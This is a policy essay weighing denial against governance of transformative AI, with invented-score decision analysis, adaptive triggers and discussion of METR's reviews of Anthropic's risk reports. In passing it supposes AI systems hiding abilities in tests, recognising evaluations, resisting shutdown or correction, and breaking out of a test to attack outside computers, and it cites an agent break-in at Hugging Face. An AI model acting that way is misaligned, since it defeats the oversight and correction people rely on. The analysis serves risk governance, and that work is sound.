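The most important question is whether people could recover from the first serious failure. A policymaker should move towards denial if there is good evidence that they could not, such as a system that hid its abilities during tests and resisted attempts to shut it down. Denial should be universal if the system would be dangerous in anyone's hands. If the danger came mainly from particular users, selective denial would give up fewer benefits. A run of smaller failures with understandable causes would favour governance, because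 regulators could learn from them, as they did in aviation.

Denial also becomes more attractive if governments can separate dangerous systems from useful ones, as they did with bombs and power stations. If only the largest training runs, or models trained on certain biological data, turned out to be dangerous, a ban could be narrow and sacrifice few of AI's benefits. But if the same model designs medicines and poisons, denying it means giving up major benefits, and rules on who may use it for what become more appealing.

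The number of capable actors also matters, as does whether it is growing or shrinking. Denial is more likely to work while a few companies control the chips and rivals are slow to replace them. Cheaper training, a strong Chinese chip industry or the release of equally capable open weights would each weaken it. Governance is more likely to work if engineers can show that a data centre is staying within a limit without exposing its secrets, and if the leading states decide that safety rules help their own industries, as countries with airlines did with aviation rules.

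Some combinations of conditions would defeat both denial and governance. For example, if small groups could cheaply build a system capable of unrecoverable harm on hardware that nobody can find, denial would have no chokepoint and inspectors would have nothing to visit. Rules about behaviour would come too late, and governments would have to rely mainly on defences they had already built.

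## Choosing a model under deep uncertainty

Policymakers may have to choose between denial and governance before they know how dangerous transformative AI will be or how long advanced chips will remain a chokepoint. They can still compare how each model would perform in several possible futures. They can also consider a staged policy, which starts with rules and monitoring and switches to denial if they observe a trigger they defined in advance.

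### A worked example

Suppose an official considers three futures. In the first, AI could cause an unrecoverable disaster, but building it still takes chips that governments can control. In the second, AI is just as dangerous, but cheap training and copied model weights have spread it too widely to control. In the third, AI causes accidents and crimes that regulators can handle.

The official scores each policy out of 100 in each future, counting safety, civil liberties, and economic and medical benefits. All the scores are invented.

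| Policy | Dangerous, lasting chokepoint | Dangerous, spreads | Manageable | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial | 80 | 30 | 30 | 46.7 | 30 | 65 |
| Governance | 35 | 45 | 95 | 58.3 | 35 | 45 |
| Staged | 65 | 42 | 85 | 64 | 42 | 15 |

Denial does well in the first future because the chokepoint holds. It fails in the second, and in the third it gives up large benefits to prevent harms that regulators could have managed. Governance has the opposite pattern. The staged policy is never the best of the three, because switching to denial takes time in the first future, the preparations for denial are wasted in the second, and monitoring slows companies down in the third.

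The official can use any of three common rules to choose among the policies. One is expected value, which multiplies each policy's score in each future by the probability of that future and adds the results. If the three futures are equally likely, the expected value is the average score, and the staged policy has the highest, at 64.

Another rule, maximin, ignores probabilities and picks the policy whose worst score is highest. The staged policy ranks first again because it never scores below 42.

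The third rule, minimax regret, favors the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best choice for a given future. Governance scores 35 in the first future, where denial scores 80, so its regret there is 45. Denial's largest regret is 65, in the third future. The staged policy's largest regret is 15, the smallest of the three.

Someone with strong beliefs about AI should still choose denial or governance over the staged policy. At probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent, denial has the highest expected value, at 70, compared with 64.7 for the staged policy and 42 for governance. At 10, 10 and 80 percent, governance has the highest expected value, at 84, compared with 78.7 for the staged policy and 35 for denial.

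But the official doesn't need exact probabilities. Suppose the second and third futures are equally likely, whatever the chance of the first. Governance then has the highest expected value if the chance of the first future is below about 18 percent, and denial does if it is above about 69 percent. In between, the staged policy is best, so two advisers who put the chance at 25 and 60 percent should both recommend it.

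All three rules have known weaknesses. Equal probabilities are also a guess, and they depend on how the official divides up the futures. Under maximin, a very unlikely future can determine the choice. Regret depends on which policies are compared, so adding a fourth can change which of the first three comes out best, even if nobody would choose the fourth. Agreement among the three rules on the best policy is somewhat reassuring, but here they all use the same invented scores.

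### If the switch comes too late

The staged policy's score of 65 in the first future assumes that the government switches to denial in time. If it switches too late, the policy protects people no better than governance would, and the score falls to 35. The staged policy's worst score is then 35 and its largest regret 45, the same as governance's. At equal probabilities it averages 54, compared with 58.3 for governance. Governance then scores at least as well in every future, so no set of probabilities could favour the staged policy.

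The official therefore has to judge how likely a timely switch is. If that chance is *q*, the staged policy's expected score in the first future is 35 + 30*q*, and its average across the three futures is:

*54 + 10q*

At equal probabilities, this beats governance if *q* is more than about 43 percent.

The required chance of switching in time can be much higher if the possible disaster is far worse than a scale of 0 to 100 allows. Suppose that in the first future, choosing governance or switching too late scores −1,000, to represent human extinction. If the three futures are equally likely, the staged policy beats denial only if the chance of switching in time is above 95 percent. If the first future has only a 5 percent chance and the other two are equally likely, a 42 percent chance of switching in time is enough.

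So people who think extinction is fairly likely and don't trust the warnings have a coherent reason to want denial from the start. They may disagree with supporters of a staged policy more about how well governments can detect and react to danger than about how bad extinction would be.

### Option value

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. In the original example, if the three futures are equally likely, an official who knew which one was coming before choosing would score 80, 45 or 95, an average of 73.3. The best permanent commitment, governance, averages 58.3. Perfect information would therefore add 15 points, and the staged policy gains 5.7 of them.

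Waiting helps only if the official learns more while there is still time to act. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, call this timing problem the Collingridge dilemma. Like the evidence dilemma, it sets the risk of ill-fitting early rules against the risk of delay, in this case that the technology will already be in the hands of people who are less willing to accept regulation and harder to regulate. They think the dilemma is especially acute for AI because both the technology and the uncertainty about it change quickly.

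A government can make an irreversible mistake by acting too late or too early. If it waits and a company releases the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall them. If it acts too early, it may create powers that outlast the reason for them. For example, when the law behind American export controls lapsed in 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep the controls in force. Presidents renewed the emergency every year, and it remained the main legal basis for the controls until Congress passed a new law in 2018.

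Emergency powers don't always last (the order against Fable 5 ended after 18 days), and a legislature can repeal a bad law. Because controls can be reversed, waiting by mistake looks worse than imposing them by mistake. That comparison changes if a government uses its control of AI to watch or weaken the people who might vote to remove that control.

Some policies are easier to change than others. A government that already inspects large data centres can tighten its limits step by step until they amount to a halt, but one that has spent years trying to dominate its rivals would find it harder to win their trust for a shared agreement. Ending a halt can also be dangerous, because if factories kept making chips while research stopped, developers could move ahead very quickly once it resumed.

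### Robust decision making

Three futures are too few for a real decision. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making to test policies against hundreds or thousands of futures. The aim is to find a robust policy, which does acceptably well across many of them even if it is the best in none. The process usually has five steps:

1. **Frame the decision.** Officials and the people affected list their aims, the available policies and the main uncertainties. For AI, the uncertainties might include how fast training gets cheaper, how soon a rival can make its own chips, and whether dangerous models behave well in tests.
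2. **Try each policy in many futures.** Analysts combine different values of the uncertain factors and estimate the result of each policy in every combination.
3. **Find where it fails.** They look for conditions that the failures have in common. A staged policy might fail mostly when a dangerous ability appears within six months of the first warning.
4. **Repair the policy.** They might add a faster legal procedure or an earlier warning, then test the new version.
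5. **Compare what is left.** Decision-makers see what each policy gains and gives up, and choose among them.

Under this approach, the advisers argue about what would have to be true for a favoured policy to fail, and then whether that seems likely enough to matter. They don't have to agree on the probability of disaster. The range from 18 to 69 percent in the worked example is a small version of the same idea.

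The method still needs a model that turns assumptions into results. Water planners can calculate fairly well what a dry decade would do to a reservoir, but there is no comparable way to calculate how a chip ban would change China's willingness to sign a treaty. For AI, the method would be most useful for exposing hidden assumptions, and officials should be wary of any precise ranking it produces.

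### Adaptive pathways

A related method, adaptive pathways, plans a sequence of policies instead of choosing one. Britain's plan to protect London from tidal floods works this way. The Environment Agency maintains the existing defences, measures the sea level, and expects to decide around 2040 how to replace or improve the Thames Barrier. The agency can decide sooner if the sea rises faster than expected.

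For AI, a government could take these steps:

1. Choose measures to start now, such as inspections of large data centres and reports of serious incidents.
2. Work out the conditions under which those measures would no longer be enough.
3. Choose signs that would show those conditions approaching, and decide who will monitor them.
4. Set triggers early enough to leave time for a response.
5. Prepare the next policy in advance, including the law, the staff and any agreement with other countries.
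6. Review the plan regularly, and relax the rules if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected.

Getting the timing right is the hardest part. A trigger has to come before the danger by at least:

*time to confirm the warning + time to decide + time to carry out the decision*

Suppose a government needs three months to confirm a warning, three to decide and twelve to put chip controls into effect, 18 months in all. If the dangerous ability doubles every six months, it will grow eightfold in that time, so the trigger has to be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. At that point the models may still seem harmless, and companies will complain that the government is overreacting.

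Winter and Bullock recommend this kind of rule, which they call an if-then commitment because it takes effect only when a specified condition occurs. The research group Convergence Analysis similarly says that a robust strategy for AI is probably a set of conditional plans, with different goals and methods for different scenarios. The triggers below are examples and would need much more precise wording in a law.

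| What to watch | Sample trigger | Prepared response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help for amateurs | In a controlled trial, novices with a model complete a difficult but harmless laboratory task twice as often as novices without it | No release of the weights, and risky help only for verified users |
| AI research by AI | Two independent measures show AI at least doubling the speed of a leading company's research | Inspectors at every large training run, and a ceiling on training ready for use |
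| Loss of control | An AI system breaks out of a test and attacks outside computers without instructions | A temporary halt to that system, and notice to other governments |
| A weakening chokepoint | Someone could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for inspectors to find | Less spending on denial and more on defences |
| Good results | Several years of independent audits without a serious failure | Lighter rules |

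It can be hard to tell whether even a fairly specific trigger has been met. Active Site's laboratory trial of novices, for example, would not have met the first trigger, but its results were too uncertain to show that the models were safely below it. A bigger trial might have settled the question but would have taken longer.

The break-in at Hugging Face, on the other hand, would clearly have met the third trigger and halted OpenAI's agents in July. Some officials would welcome that, while others would say the trigger is too sensitive. It would be better to have that argument before an incident than in the hours after one.

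### False alarms

How sure an official should be before acting depends partly on how easily the government can undo the response. In the worked example, a missed warning lowers the staged policy's score in the first future from 65 to 35, a loss of 30 points. A false alarm in the third future lowers the score from 85 to 30, a loss of 55, if the resulting ban becomes permanent. With the second future left out for simplicity, the official should switch to denial only if the chance of real danger is at least 65 percent.

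If the halt were temporary and a false alarm meant a loss of only 5 points, a 14 percent chance would be enough. A government that wants to act on early and uncertain warnings should therefore make its first response easy to reverse. For example, a law could end an emergency halt after 30 days unless an independent panel reviews the evidence and agrees to renew the halt. This would also reduce the risk that emergency powers persist.

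When a company is deciding whether to release a model's weights, delay is the reversible choice because the company can still release them later. Even a doubtful warning can therefore justify waiting.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's advice to prepare now and regulate later, which they call "radical optionality", is the most developed proposal for keeping both models available. It assumes that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, that its abilities and risks are deeply uncertain, that some government oversight is inevitable, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

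Most of their measures would help a government see what is happening. They want companies to report safety information to the government and publish a less sensitive version. Independent auditors would check whether companies' safety policies were adequate and whether the companies followed them. Employees could report serious dangers without retaliation, even if nobody had broken a law. The government would pay for more technical staff, and might keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies.

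Some of these measures require little work. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made developers report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

They also want regulators to be able to update definitions quickly. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months, DeepSeek had produced a leading reasoning model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have needed to pass another bill to cover such models. An agency could have changed the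 definition much sooner, although voters have less control over agencies.

The argument for gathering information and building expertise is strong, because both denial and governance need them. A weaker argument is that governments should spend almost any amount on these measures, since even a 5 percent chance of helping with so important a transition would justify the cost. But a small chance of a very small improvement might not be worth much, and officials have other emergencies to prepare for. Expert staff are scarcer than money, so a government still has to decide which measures come first.

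Keeping denial available may also require more than they suggest. A government that wants to be able to limit computing power later has to know where the chips are and stop the chokepoint from weakening in the meantime, which may mean restricting sales of chipmaking equipment today. If it wants to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, it can't let the developer release the weights. They recommend better protection against theft for much the same reason, but would rely mostly on voluntary standards and conditions on government contracts.

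The proposal is also unclear about how the government would act on a warning. It deliberately leaves out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to punish its opponents or entrench itself. The proposal's main example is the American government's dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. The concern is serious, but a government with excellent information and no legal power to act on it doesn't really have an option. A narrow power with a short time limit and outside review would fill the gap with less risk than a broad one.

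Winter and Bullock oppose an international ban on frontier AI and think it has no realistic chance in the near future. They argue that people who disagree should still support their measures while campaigning for stronger ones. That seems right for most of the measures, but it is less persuasive as an argument for delaying binding rules, because someone who expects the danger within two years would give up the period when those rules could help most.

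### Measures that help under several regimes

Emery-Xu and colleagues look for useful measures at the international level. They compare three regimes that governments could set up:

- Major powers could keep advanced AI, deny it to others and agree on norms for using it, much as they did with nuclear weapons.
- Every country could accept limits on developing AI, with either governments or an international body enforcing them.
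- A single international organisation could control the most advanced AI, as American planners proposed for nuclear energy in 1946.

They think it is too soon to say which model would be most feasible. They find no clear example of major powers agreeing not to develop a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Nonproliferation among the major powers has better precedents and needs less intrusive monitoring, but it may not be safe enough, because the states that keep the technology can still cause a disaster with it.

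Emery-Xu and colleagues think the choice of model depends partly on whether the incentive to take dangerous risks falls as AI improves. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, another warhead added little to their security, which made limits easier to accept. Something similar could happen if developers learned to build a very capable kind of AI that they could reliably control. They would have little reason to gamble on a slightly stronger system of another kind, so keeping the technology among a few states might be enough. But if every advance in AI keeps bringing a large advantage, even a small group of states could go on taking risks until one went badly wrong.

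Even without knowing which of these will happen, they conclude that various policies would be highly valuable under all three regimes. A register of advanced chips is probably a good example. They suggest it to keep large amounts of computing power from spreading beyond the major powers. It would also help inspectors check compliance with a limit on training, and an international monopoly would need it to find competitors.

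Chip registers and detection methods face the same timing problem as triggers. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that any system of verified limits has to detect a forbidden project before it can significantly change the balance of power, with enough time for other states to stop it. If a secret project needs nine months to succeed and inspectors usually find such projects after seven, other governments have two months to agree on a response and carry it out. Better detection won't help much if they take six months to agree.

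Convergence Analysis offers a similar test. When no overall strategy is clearly best, it prefers measures that support several, such as building up organisations that work on AI governance. It warns that other measures help one strategy at the expense of another. For instance, selling advanced chips to a rival might improve the chances of an agreement but would weaken denial if the talks failed. If few measures support several strategies, Convergence Analysis thinks it may be better to commit fully to one.

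Governments would also have to maintain these arrangements through quiet periods. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the strict Cold War export controls of CoCom gave way to the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement once the Soviet threat had gone. Companies want sales, excluded countries want access, and officials find it harder to justify the cost when nothing has gone wrong. A staged policy faces the same pressure, because its monitoring may produce reassuring results for years before it finds a serious problem.

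### Resilience

Both denial and governance could fail, so governments also need to consider resilience, meaning how well society would cope with dangerous AI already in use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond nonproliferation and model safety.

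Their position builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a potential superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations adapt. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless institutions find better ways to test drugs.

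Resilience could include faster repair of software flaws, hospitals that can cope with an epidemic, and power stations that can run when their AI systems fail. It is attractive under deep uncertainty because it doesn't depend on knowing who will attack or which model they will use. In the worked example, if better defences add 20 points to every policy in the future where dangerous AI spreads, the staged policy's worst score rises from 42 to 62. The defences make the future in which every policy does badly much less harmful, but they don't settle the choice between denial and governance because they help both equally.

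But building them is slow, and the need is growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core functions of American critical infrastructure faster than safeguards can keep up. If one model runs many power and water systems, a single fault or a sudden government order could disrupt all of them. The Fable 5 shutdown was a mild example. A government that may need to switch off a model should make sure essential services can manage without it.

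Resilience works best against failures that leave people able to respond. It would help a lot against fraud, cyberattacks and perhaps many biological attacks, but much less against an AI system that could resist correction and keep improving. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that better AI will overcome every practical obstacle to its influence. If they are right, those obstacles give people more time for warnings and repairs. But governments that relied mainly on resilience would have no backup if a system could overcome or bypass them.

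They also want early warnings about AI that automates AI research. They think most tests put too much weight on tasks whose answers are easy to check. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced, which suggests that open-ended research was still beyond those systems. The result is useful, but it covers only particular models on a small number of questions, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

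### Warnings that come too late

The main objection to staging is that a clear warning may never come, or may come after the government has lost the power to act. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways this could happen among the limitations of its assessment. Anthropic's models might have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes, and they might change suddenly as they grow.

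METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic suggest how hard such warnings are to interpret. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those pursuing goals their developers did not intend) had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

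This is troubling for a staged policy. If the models were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to do great harm, that protection will weaken as they improve. The policy would then depend more on the ability to detect misalignment, which the reviewers doubted. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

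The evidence on automated research is more mixed. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If officials learn only four months later that the threshold may have been crossed, they have much less time to respond than the plan was meant to provide.

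The dispute was partly over small differences between uncertain numbers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Nobody can measure research speed accurately enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much, but a trigger set at exactly 2 would fire at one and not the other.

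Outsiders also couldn't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said this was to protect information that could help its competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. The law could let a government agency demand the material while protecting trade secrets, but the evidence would still be ambiguous.

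Sometimes a test produces no usable result. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that METR tried and failed in June 2026 to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself. A trigger based on that measurement would not have fired, and officials might easily have mistaken this for good news.

Governments can reduce these problems by setting triggers on things that are easier to measure, such as the computing power used in a training run, as well as on what a model does. They can combine several signs, so that a model would have to evade more than one kind of test. They can also decide in advance to treat a failed measurement as a warning. Under that rule, METR's inability to measure GPT-5.6 Sol would have led to closer monitoring or a short delay until the evaluators had a better test.

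All of this produces more false alarms. A government that treated every unclear result as dangerous might halt so many models that its staged policy became denial in practice. It would then have most of the drawbacks of denial and be less honest about them. That is another reason to begin with small responses, such as giving inspectors more access or delaying the release of weights, and to save a full halt for stronger evidence.

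Even a well-designed trigger applies only to the companies a government can reach. If the United States paused its developers on a doubtful warning and China did not, the United States might lose its lead without preventing the danger. Knowing this, officials would be tempted to explain the warning away. Rival governments could reduce that temptation by agreeing on triggers before either knew whose model would set one off first.
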